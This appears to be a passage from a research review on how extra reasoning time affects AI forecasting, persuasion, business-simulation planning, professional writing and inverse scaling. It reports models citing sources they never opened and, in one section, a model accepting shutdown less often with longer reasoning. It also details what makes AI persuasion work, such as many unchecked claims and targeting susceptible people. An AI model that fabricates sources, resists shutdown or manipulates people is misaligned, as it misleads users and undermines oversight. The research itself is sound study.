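Liptay and colleagues built a system that scored 0.119, so the best single agent, which scored 0.130, had room to improve by at least 0.011 with the available sources. They also asked human experts to examine 130 of that agent's worst forecasts, and the experts found serious reasoning errors in only 24. Most of the others may have been bad luck, though experts can miss errors that they would make themselves. Anyone who predicts that AI will not much exceed trained human forecasters is assuming that people are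 already close to the lowest possible error, which no one has shown.

The floor also depends on how far ahead the event is. Suppose two evenly matched teams play a best-of-three series. Before the first game, the best estimate is 50%, so the floor is 0.25. After one game, the leader has a 75% chance, and the floor drops to 0.19. After two games, the series is equally likely to be finished or tied, so the average floor is 0.125. Forecasters who wait get better scores without thinking harder. Dominus found that, on 3,175 ForecastBench questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.084, while prices from ten days later had a score of 0.077.

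The type of question can matter even more. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If those prices are right, the floor for these questions is below 0.05. Whether a share price will rise over the next month is often close to a coin toss, with a floor near 0.25. Murphy's best system scored about 0.02 on market questions and 0.14 on dataset questions, but because the floors differ, it wasn't necessarily seven times further from the floor on dataset questions.

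Conditional questions are harder to score. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, and gives the example of how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats win, nobody will see what the market would have done under the Republicans, no matter how long the AI thinks about the comparison.

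## Persuasion: problems whose limit is the audience

The listener limits how well an AI can persuade, much as the available evidence limits how well it can forecast. Listeners may already hold firm views, lose interest or distrust the speaker. However long the AI spends deciding what to write, it can only persuade people who read the result and are willing to change their minds.

### What a persuasion score measures

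In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with an AI or read a message, and then rate it again. A randomly chosen control group gets no persuasion. The persuasive effect is the treated group's average final rating minus the control group's, so averages of 58 and 50 give an effect of eight points. That average could mean that everyone moved by eight points, or that a tenth of the group moved by 80 and the rest didn't move.

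Some researchers measure persuasion by counting supporters instead of averaging ratings. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. On an immigration policy, conversations with AI raised the share of supporters by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. This measure counts a move from neutral to slight agreement as a full conversion, so these figures look larger than shifts in average ratings.

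A change in stated attitude may not last. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after conversations about British policies (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance.

AI can also change people's attitudes more without changing their actions more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the first, prompting the model to give facts about the issue moved attitudes almost three times as much as other prompts did, but produced no more signatures.

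Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in that experiment, the effect on attitudes didn't predict the effect on signing. This is weaker evidence because each combination had only about 430 people, so chance alone would shift its signing rate by about two points.

### Where the listener may set a ceiling

Someone who rates a policy at 90 can move up by at most ten points. Opponents have more room to move but may be more committed to their view. In the conversations about British policies, 48% of initial opponents became supporters after talking with an AI. However, Hackenburg and colleagues let competitive debaters pick the policies they expected to argue most persuasively, so people may hold firmer views on other subjects.

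People's attention also limits persuasion. The AI in those conversations wrote about 1,900 words in total, which takes around eight minutes to read. A model with a thousand times the thinking budget would still have to fit its case into roughly that length, so the extra thinking could only improve its choice of words. Participants were also paid, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is uncertain to what extent people would hold such long conversations voluntarily.

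The evidence on distrust is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that reading a general warning before talking with a model gave people some protection. But *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect.

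### Model size and single messages

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models persuade better. Twenty-four models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words each on ten US policy issues, and the experiment included 25,982 American adults. A message from an average-sized model moved opinion by 5.8 points.

A tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, added about 2.9 points. The paper calls this sharply diminishing returns, but a log-linear rise is not yet a plateau. The reason size helped is better evidence for one. Larger models more reliably wrote readable messages that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, and after the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores on this measure, so they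 could not improve further this way.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages, but noted that models trained to persuade might exceed it.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

The largest experiments cover conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion 41% more than a single message from GPT-4o did, and 52% more than one from GPT-4.5, so part of the limit on single messages comes from the format. This advantage may not hold everywhere, since Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which neither conversations nor customised messages did better than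 one basic argument.

The table separates the effects of several changes to the persuading model.

| Change | Added effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.50 |
| Training open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
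| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A learned scorer choosing each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| The same scorer, leading commercial models | 0.63 |

Among the commercial models, size had no reliable effect. Personalisation never added more than one point. It used the listener's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age and party.

The density of factual claims mattered much more. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true. The newer GPT-4o became more persuasive when told to use facts, but the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a Llama model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making more claims.

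The effect of a prompt to use facts also varies by model. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of supporters from 17 percentage points to 20, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, prompt and training. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

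### Choosing the best of several replies

The learned scorer is the closest of these tests to extra thinking time. The researchers trained the scorer, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in a later experiment, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

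This help raised a small Llama model's effect from about six points to nine, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter.

Each experiment tested only one number of candidates, so the results don't show how gains change as candidates are added. As a rough projection, if the quality of replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 replies would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, the best of 120 about 2.6, and the best of 1,200 about 3.3. The open models' gain of 2.3 points would grow to 3.7 with 120 candidates and 4.7 with 1,200, while the commercial models' gain of 0.6 would reach about 1 with ten times as many candidates. Real gains could be smaller if the scorer overrated some of the extra replies.

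The scorer also had information about how thousands of real listeners had reacted, which a model would not get by thinking for longer.

### The missing experiment on reasoning time

No published experiment seems to have given one model several reasoning budgets and measured how well it persuades people at each. In the petition experiments, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues left all the models' settings at their defaults. The claim that persuasion plateaus with more thinking time is therefore an inference from other comparisons.

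*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly, using AI models as the audience. Three models tried to talk other models out of correct answers, with reasoning switched on and off. When the listener saw only the final message, reasoning lowered the success rate of two persuaders by 8.7 and 2.4 points and raised the third's by 1.7 points.

Showing the reasoning to the listener raised success by 21 points on average, but much of the gain may have come from the added length. In one comparison, persuasion worked 46% of the time without the reasoning, 66% with it, 62% with meaningless padding of the same length, and 71% with the conclusion repeated. People would probably find padding less convincing, so these figures are weak evidence about human listeners.

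Reasoning could also help a model work out what a listener thinks. *PerSo* (2026) tested this by switching reasoning on and off in three sizes of Qwen 3.5. Reasoning helped the models recognise emotions in persuasion scenarios but made them slightly worse at identifying beliefs and intentions. Persuasion may not require understanding the listener, however. In *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind*, models persuaded human listeners better than people did, apparently without reasoning explicitly about the listener's mind.

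### More information or better arguments

The experiments on British policies are the best evidence of where AI's advantage comes from. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than the debaters'. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied how it would have replied in their earlier conversations, its lead was 4.1 points.

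The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests the AI had been winning by delivering more information, since better arguments should have kept it ahead even in short messages.

However, the software added the delay artificially to match the debaters' pace, so the experiment doesn't show what a model could achieve by spending those 90 seconds thinking about its next 50 words.

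The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the unrestricted one made about 37 and was 4.2 points more persuasive. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, which fits the data well, a tenfold increase from 37 claims to 370 would add about 8.6 points. That is a large effect, but the other person would have to read some 19,000 words, which takes well over an hour.

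*Just the Facts* found that asking the AI to be concise halved the length of its replies and removed about a third of its claims, without detectably weakening its effect on conspiracy beliefs. This may not contradict the logarithmic relationship, which predicts a loss of only about 1.5 points from such a cut, because similar comparisons in the study were uncertain by about four points either way. Making the AI argue without any evidence clearly weakened its effect.

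### Repeated contact and trust

Several conversations might persuade people more than a single one. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If each monthly conversation added ten points and 40% of the total effect survived until the next one, the effect just after each conversation would reach 15.6 points by the third and approach 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, it would approach about 50 points, but only if later conversations worked as well as the first, which nobody has shown.

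Some effects may fade more slowly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, found that the shift in moral judgments was still present after two weeks.

Evidence from repeated conversations suggests that AI's ability to persuade many listeners is limited. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a study in which 770 Italian adults talked with AI in four rounds. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed these conversations in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* and concluded that the models persuaded only people who were already susceptible, through trust in AI and emotional appeals.

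A long relationship might create that trust. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicts that AI systems with personal connections to their users could be much more persuasive. The large experiments can't test this prediction because they involved strangers. They suggest that rapport within a single conversation adds little, since human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. People may also have an advantage over AI, because a friend or family doctor starts with more trust.

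### Choosing whom to persuade

A campaign can get better results by choosing its audience. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't yet support it. A campaign that wants signatures can therefore approach its supporters, which is easier than changing minds.

Some people are also easier to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled three experiments and found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to sway. The persuader's success rate was 3.9 points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. Choosing listeners by this trait might achieve more than tailoring the message to each of them, although the study measured answers to questions and the personalisation figure comes from political opinions.

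Choosing receptive people raises the average effect without making anyone easier to persuade, and the campaign still has to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. For mass persuasion, reaching more people may matter more than improving the arguments.

### Learning from millions of conversations

A company with millions of users could find improvements that are too small for these experiments to detect. Suppose individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the company tries two ways of arguing in 1,000 conversations each, chance will typically produce a difference of about 0.9 points between their averages. With a million conversations each, that difference falls to about 0.03 points, so the company could reliably detect an improvement of 0.1 points. Fifty such improvements,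 if they added up, would total five points, slightly more than the AI's lead over elite debaters.

The scorer trained on 56,283 conversations shows that feedback from listeners can help, at least with weaker models. But the commercial models gained little from it, and training open models to imitate successful conversations had almost no effect. The debaters also received feedback on how much each of their earlier conversations had changed opinions. They improved by one point, which could have been due to chance.

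Learning at scale also requires a record of what worked. A shop or a charity can see who pays after a conversation, but a political campaign would have to survey people to see if their opinions had changed, and again months later to see if the change had lasted.

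## Planning and open-ended work: late, contested or missing feedback

Planners often wait a long time to learn whether a plan worked, and sometimes people can't agree on whether it did. A political campaign, for example, may wait months to learn whether its arguments worked. But "planning" also covers puzzles with exact answers, so a good result on one planning test may be weak evidence of performance on another.

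Finding the shortest route for a bakery's van around 13 shops is a puzzle with a known goal and known rules. The map contains all the information needed, and adding up the distances shows which of two routes is shorter. An AI can compare thousands of routes without moving the van, so a longer search can keep finding shorter routes until it finds the shortest.

When an AI runs the bakery for a year, customers and competitors respond to its decisions. If it raises prices, customers may drift away weeks later, and a rival may open across the street. The AI can compare plans in advance, but it learns much of what matters only by acting, and it can't repeat the year to test a different plan.

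The bakery's owners may also disagree about what its ten-year strategy should achieve. Suppose one wants 50 branches and the other wants to keep a single shop and work fewer hours. An AI could write a thousand strategies, probably including some that each owner would love, but more searching can't settle whose wishes should count.

### Puzzles that get harder

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, compared five reasoning models and four conventional models on eight tasks. The table shows average accuracy on four of the tasks.

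| Task | Reasoning models | Conventional models |
|---|---|---|
| Find true-or-false settings that satisfy a list of logical rules (3SAT) | 96% for the best | 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Find the shortest round trip through a set of cities | 56% for the best | 13% for the best |
| Find a meeting time that meets every constraint | 80% or more for three models | Below 50% for three models |
| Answer questions about a marked path through a maze | About 80% for o1 and o3-mini, 40% to 50% for the others | 40% to 50% |

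Training a model to reason at length usually helped a great deal, but on the maze questions DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did worse than Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional one.

The returns to longer reasoning also changed as the problems became harder. On the calendar task, reasoning models used more tokens as the constraints tightened, and their accuracy held up fairly well. On the round-trip task, token use stopped rising at about 11 cities, while accuracy fell quickly. The number of possible solutions probably explains some of the difference. A calendar has a limited number of slots, which a model can test one by one. Six cities allow only 60 round trips, but 13 allow about 240 million.

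Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts to find the shortest round trip through each list of cities. On an easy set, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 42% to 95%, nearly matching o1. On a hard set, the extra attempts made no significant difference, because the model hardly ever produced the shortest route. If it had, comparing the lengths of the 256 routes would have been enough to find it. For a 13-city problem, 256 random guesses would have about a one in a million chance of including the shortest route.

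These models all date from early 2025 or before, and later ones can avoid much of the difficulty by writing programs. Balachandran and colleagues had a computer try every route to produce their answer key, which a current coding agent could also do. Later models also do well on short tasks in which the environment responds. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on Thomson Reuters's AI models for legal and other professional work, gives scores of 98% and 100% for two open models on a test of telephone-company customer service with a simulated customer.

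### How errors add up

Long plans are harder partly because they give an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step plan only 37% of the time (0.99^100). The agent does much better if it detects and repairs its mistakes.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
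|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| Half | 61% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 61% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 95% |

Extra thinking time can help a great deal if the agent uses it to look for errors and has feedback that reveals them. A programmer sees a failed test within seconds. A manager who sets a bad price in January may not see customers cancel until March. By then the manager may also have changed the product and the advertising, and can easily blame the wrong decision.

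Mistakes in business often cost a little every week until someone corrects them, and seldom ruin everything at once. An unnoticed error that costs a company 1% of its remaining cash each week would halve the cash in about 70 weeks.

### Actions that can't be undone

A model that solves a puzzle in one attempt out of three can try again when it fails. If the same model runs a company with the same odds, its chance of success stays at one in three, because it can't start over after a bankruptcy. It also can't undo deleting the only copy of a file or sending an embarrassing email to every customer.

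The agent can still draft many plans, predict the result of each and carry out the most promising one. How much this helps depends on how accurate its predictions are, because a plan with a high forecast, like an answer with a high score, may be overrated. The agent can reduce this risk with a small trial, such as testing a new price on a few customers, but this is slow, and more thinking won't make the customers react sooner.

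### Running a simulated company

Several benchmarks from 2026 combine late feedback with irreversible actions by putting an AI in charge of a simulated company. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), 16 models each ran a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it must infer both from sales records, cancellations and social media posts. Customers' tastes drift, competitors improve their products, and the run ends if the company's cash falls below zero.

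Each model had three runs at its highest reasoning setting. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. Claude Fable 5 ended its best run with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Four models went bankrupt in all three runs.

The cost of running a model was a poor guide to its profits. The best runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each cost about $154, but GPT-5.5 finished with only $33,000. Opus 4.8's best run cost more than Fable 5's ($348 against $265) but earned far less. These figures compare different models, so they don't show what any one model would gain from a larger computing budget.

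The better models made better use of the available evidence. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote programs to estimate which customers would leave and when payments would arrive. In the first four weeks, their forecasts of the company's cash a month ahead were much more accurate than those of three weaker models. They also put more of their advertising money into the most effective channel for each customer group, although the simulator doesn't disclose which channel that is. The weaker models did worse at this than if they had chosen channels at random.

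*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in a one-year simulation with difficult clients and a growing payroll. Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, and GLM-5 with $1.21 million at one eleventh of the computing cost.

### Poor planning or poor measurement

In *CEO-Bench*, a simple set of rules beat every model, finishing with $15.8 million. The rules kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted capacity to recent use. However, Chen and colleagues found them by trying many versions in the simulator and keeping the best, while an agent had to learn about the market during a single run. The result shows that a simple profitable strategy existed, but a human manager might not have found it at the first attempt either.

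The result was the opposite in *FM-Bench* (2026), a simulation where agents manage an organisation against rivals. Every model lasted to the end, while fixed scripts failed in seven of nine runs. Whether AI agents beat simple rules depends heavily on how carefully the rules were chosen.

Three runs are also too few to rank models whose results vary this much. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, so it averaged about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero. Ranking models by their best run favours those that take large risks. All the runs also used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, so the results may not hold in other versions of the market.

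Some of the failures may come from the agents' memory. To keep the text manageable, Chen and colleagues' harness erased the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, except for its instructions and a file of its notes. On ARC-AGI-3, a set-up that preserved the model's reasoning raised scores by dozens of points, so a better memory might help here too. A faulty harness can also make an agent seem to plan poorly, as it did in SELF-POT's app tasks.

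Chen and colleagues tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their developers' commercial coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The models took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. This may mean that doing more work each day improves results, but the harnesses also differ in other ways, and Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused the change.

Chen and colleagues ran two further tests to find out what makes the simulation difficult. Removing the competitor made it much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that a changing market accounts for much of the difficulty. When the simulation was shortened to 50 days, none of the models tested made a profit. The researchers conclude that models also struggle to coordinate decisions towards a short-term goal. That follows only if a profit is possible in 50 days, because a company pays for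 advertising and research well before it gets the money back.

Scores can also depend on the opponents. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six AI agents run the farms, roasters and shops in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one roaster, and a single fixed model runs the other five firms. The best model bought its supplies far more cheaply than the others. It may have been good at negotiating in general, or only with that particular fixed model.

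These problems are hard to avoid. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a tension between realism and ease of scoring, because real markets have hidden conditions and no single correct course of action, while simplified ones leave out much of what makes business difficult. Researchers could still measure the returns to thinking time more directly by keeping the model and harness fixed, varying the reasoning budget, and averaging the results over many versions of the market.

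### Writing without a right answer

When an AI writes a legal memo or a research report, there may never be a clear result to learn from. *Test-Time Scaling in the Wild* (by Romano, Raj and colleagues, as summarised in *Thomson*) compared ways of using extra computation on open-ended writing in specialised subjects, with the same token budget for each method. The methods included selection by score, tree search, revision, and fusion, in which a model reads several answers and writes a new one.

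The best answer kept improving as the number of attempts grew, but it was hard to turn the collection into one good final answer. Romano and colleagues measured how much of the "headroom", the gap in quality between an average answer and the best one available, each method recovered. Choosing an answer by a learned score recovered about 15%, and fusion recovered about 40%. If an average answer is worth 60 points and the best is worth 80, selection would produce an answer worth about 63 and fusion one worth about 68.

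A simple model shows why selection does so badly. Suppose the answers' true quality and learned scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. Picking the top-scoring answer then recovers a share ρ of the headroom on average, however many answers there are, so a recovery of 15% corresponds to a correlation of 0.15. At that correlation, going from ten answers to 100 improves the best answer by about one standard deviation, but the selected one by only about 0.15 standard deviations.

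Fusion can do better because it combines good points from several answers, but in Thomson Reuters's own tests it soon stopped improving. With four calls, three to write drafts and one to combine them, the company's large model gained between 1.4 and 8.8 points on a range of legal, tax, financial and general tests. Doubling the calls to eight brought no further gain on four of the five groups of tests where the company tried it. The extra drafts may well have contained better material that the model didn't include in the final answer. Another way of combining drafts might therefore go further.

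The company's extra training raised scores about as much as fusion did. On four groups of tests, the original model averaged 71.2 with fusion, while the version trained for professional work averaged 71.9 with a single attempt, using about a quarter of the computation.

As with HealthBench, some of the flatness could come from the graders. On a set of legal questions, *Thomson* reports a correlation of only 0.35 between four experts' judgements and the scores of an AI judge that gave each answer one overall mark. The correlation rose to 0.78 with a more careful method, which used an expert-approved answer to list the points that any good answer must include, then checked for each one separately. This method works well for testing models, but it can't select among answers to a new question, because there is no expert-approved answer to work from.

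Experts also disagree about how good an answer is. Thomson Reuters has its experts mark answers separately and then discuss their differences, and a neutral expert settles any deadlock. This produces consistent scores to test against, but a client with different priorities may prefer an answer that scored lower.

Even open-ended work has parts that are easy to check. Thomson Reuters tested AI research agents, which search for documents and write reports with citations. On tax questions, 12 models scored 0.97 to 0.99 for coherence but only 0.48 to 0.77 for completeness. Extra thinking time could help an agent find a rule it had missed, but coherence had little room to improve. While collecting training examples, the company also found that models sometimes answered without searching and invented their sources, typically citing seven web addresses they had never opened. A short program can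 catch this by checking whether the agent used its search tools.

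## When more thinking makes answers worse

Inverse scaling means that accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. Extra reasoning also wastes money on a plateau, where the score stays the same, but under inverse scaling it makes the model miss questions it would have got right with a smaller budget.

A common explanation is overthinking, in which the model keeps reasoning after it has reached the right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but keeps the right answer, from harmful overthinking, which ends in a wrong one. Only harmful overthinking can cause inverse scaling.

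### Tasks that reveal the effect

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, on four kinds of task:

- counting two objects when the question also contains irrelevant mathematics or code
- predicting a student's grade from habits such as study time, sleep and exercise
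- solving logic puzzles about a row of people, with dozens of clues about their hobbies, sports and so on
- answering multiple-choice questions about risky behaviour in advanced AI, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they set a budget, either by telling the model to use its full allowance of up to 16,384 tokens or, for OpenAI's models, by choosing the low, medium or high setting. In the second, they let the model choose its own length, collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning, and compared accuracy at each rank.

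In one counting question, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% chance that they are imported and a 61% chance that they came from certain friends. You probably have no more than 38 games, and the number is probably even. The task is to work out how many games you have. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With the largest reasoning budget, it considered 2 several times but kept returning to the percentages, reasoning that such precise numbers might be clues. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, which is even and below 38.

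On the counting questions that included irrelevant mathematics, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With irrelevant code, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's models were mostly unaffected by these distractions but had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often started solving the birthday problem. With assigned reasoning budgets, o3 did better when extra irrelevant text made the puzzle harder to recognise.

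When predicting students' grades, several models gave too much weight to plausible but unhelpful details. Study time best predicted the real grades, but with more reasoning Opus 4 relied less on it and more on sleep and stress. For a student whose real grade was 7.3 out of 10, it predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a small reasoning budget and 5 with the largest, mainly because the student slept little and exercised for nine hours a day. Showing the models other students' habits and grades stopped the decline in accuracy for nearly all of them, because the examples provided the missing information about how habits and grades were related.

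In the logic puzzles, the longest answers often tried every possible arrangement and questioned deductions that were already sound.

Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on four standard arithmetic tests, so these results don't mean that it usually hurts. Adding irrelevant remarks about philosophy or psychology to the counting questions also had almost no effect, so distractions seem to do harm mainly when they look like something the model should calculate.

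### What a questionnaire about shutdown can show

Longer reasoning also changed how Claude Sonnet 4 answered questions about being turned off. In a typical question, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and must answer whether it is okay with that. As Claude's reasoning grew longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and barely changed for DeepSeek R1.

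Gema and colleagues highlighted this questionnaire because its trend was unusually clear. Most results on the other 14 were flat or noisy. But a 13-point fall across 953 questions is too large to be a chance result picked from many comparisons.

The result shows what Sonnet 4 writes when someone asks about shutdown, not that the model has a lasting wish to survive or would act to prevent a shutdown. Its longer answers often included doubts about whether its stated preference was real or simulated. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Hot Mess of AI* where Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time they asked it the same question about disconnection, so a single answer reveals little about any stable preference.

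The questionnaire is still a useful warning that a developer who checks a model's answers only with short reasoning may not see the answers users get with long reasoning. To learn about behaviour, researchers would have to give the model a realistic chance to avoid shutdown while varying its reasoning budget.

### Confusion can cause both length and errors

A confused model may write more and also be more likely to get the answer wrong. Long reasoning would then accompany errors without causing them.

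Longer answers can be less accurate because harder questions prompt more reasoning, even when that reasoning helps. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 12,000 on hard ones and gets 45% right. Accuracy falls by 50 points as length increases, yet cutting the hard answers short might reduce their accuracy to 20%. Many published correlations don't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. For example, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors on questions about other people's beliefs cluster in very long responses, most of all on the hardest test.

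Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues had four open models answer each question 20 times. On competition mathematics, one model's shortest attempts were right 63.4% of the time and its longest 28.9%. They also confirmed that harder questions need longer reasoning.

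This comparison only partly answers the objection. One attempt may start well and finish quickly, while another makes a mistake and runs long as the model tries to recover. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes this explanation. The pattern also varies. When Hägele and colleagues divided each question's attempts into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was less consistent but about equally accurate.

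Assigning the budget is a better test, because the researchers choose it before anyone knows whether the model will get confused. If average accuracy over all attempts is lower with the larger budget, the budget instruction must have caused the fall. Gema and colleagues' two set-ups gave very different results for the same nine models:

| Task | Assigned budget | Model chooses its own length |
|---|---|---|
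| Counting with irrelevant mathematics | 3 fell, 3 rose, 3 showed no clear trend | 7 fell, 2 were flat |
| Logic puzzles | 4 rose, 5 showed no clear trend | All 9 fell |

On the counting task, the three models whose accuracy fell with longer assigned budgets were all Claude models, so the harm from longer reasoning is well supported for them. On the logic puzzles, it seems more likely that confusion caused both the longer reasoning and the errors. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that an assigned budget may help a model explore in a more disciplined way. Confusion could also explain the largest drop they report, in which DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% on counting questions with five distractors, because the drop appeared only when the model chose its own reasoning length.

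Assigning a budget also has a weakness, because telling a model to use every token may suggest that an easy question is hard. The researchers therefore ran a version that told models they didn't have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still became less accurate on the counting task.

Confusion and length can also reinforce each other, because a model rereads its own mistakes. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested this by editing 80 of DeepSeek R1's wrong attempts at mathematics problems. They cut each attempt off after its last abandoned approach and had the model continue from there. It reached the right answer 9.7% of the time with the abandoned approach left in, and 23.8% with it deleted. Replacing the approach with a short summary gave 22.6%, so most of the harm came from its full text. The average effect over all attempts is probably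 smaller, since the researchers edited only attempts that had ended in a wrong answer.

### Abandoning a right answer

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tracked how the answers of two open 32-billion-parameter models changed as the models reasoned for longer. They controlled the length by adding the word "Wait" to a model's reasoning if it began to finish early, and by making it answer when it reached the budget.

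On 60 AIME problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% with 16,000. On GPQA Diamond, it peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000.

The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it reached the correct total of 220 after 4,000 tokens, then raised the possibility of double-counting and changed the answer to 198. In 16 cases it tried another method and made a mistake, and in 10 its reasoning became repetitive and unfocused.

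These cases are more convincing than the totals. One AIME problem is worth 1.7 points, so a fall of 0.9 points is about half a problem, which is impossible with one answer per problem. Zhou and colleagues also report that after 12,000 tokens, 24 answers changed from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33.

The best reasoning length depended strongly on difficulty. On 500 mathematics problems grouped into five difficulty levels, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. This fits the condition for useful revision, since a model starts with more right answers on easy problems and revision can change more of them to wrong ones.

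Adding "Wait" may cause some of the drop in accuracy, since it implies that the answer needs rechecking. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used a similar method to raise average reasoning from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens, and accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.3%. Zhou and colleagues checked for this effect by looking at attempts that ran past 8,000 tokens without any prompting, and found a similar decline. But their check mixed problems of different difficulty, and most of the long attempts were at hard ones, so the model's confusion on those problems could explain the decline.

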